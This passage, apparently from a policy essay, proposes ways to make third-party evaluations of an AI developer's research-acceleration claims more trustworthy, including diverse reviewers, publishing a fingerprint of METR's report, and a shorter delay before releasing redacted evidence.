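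Longino's argument suggests choosing reviewers who start from different assumptions. An economist who doubts that AI can speed up research much would be a better choice than another evaluator with METR's outlook. If the two teams still agreed, readers would have more reason to believe them. If they disagreed, they could publish the size of the disagreement and as much about its cause as secrecy allowed.

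Delayed release is the only one of these remedies that would eventually let anyone examine the evidence. Anthropic could publish each model's index scores when it releases the model, since customers can then test it anyway. Evidence about training methods would have to wait longer. In the meantime, METR could publish a digital fingerprint of its full report, so that readers could later verify that nobody had altered the text.

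The delay must be short enough for the evidence to affect decisions. With an 18-month wait, the redacted pages would appear in May 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an AI system that can make progress on AI research by March of that year, according to The Indian Express, so the evidence about acceleration might arrive too late to help people prepare for it. Faster progress also makes secrets go out of date sooner. If Anthropic now advances twice as fast as before, a training method becomes as outdated in nine months as it once did in eighteen. A developer that is far behind could still learn something from it, so Anthropic might reasonably withhold the few details most useful to such a rival, but it could release the rest in August 2027.
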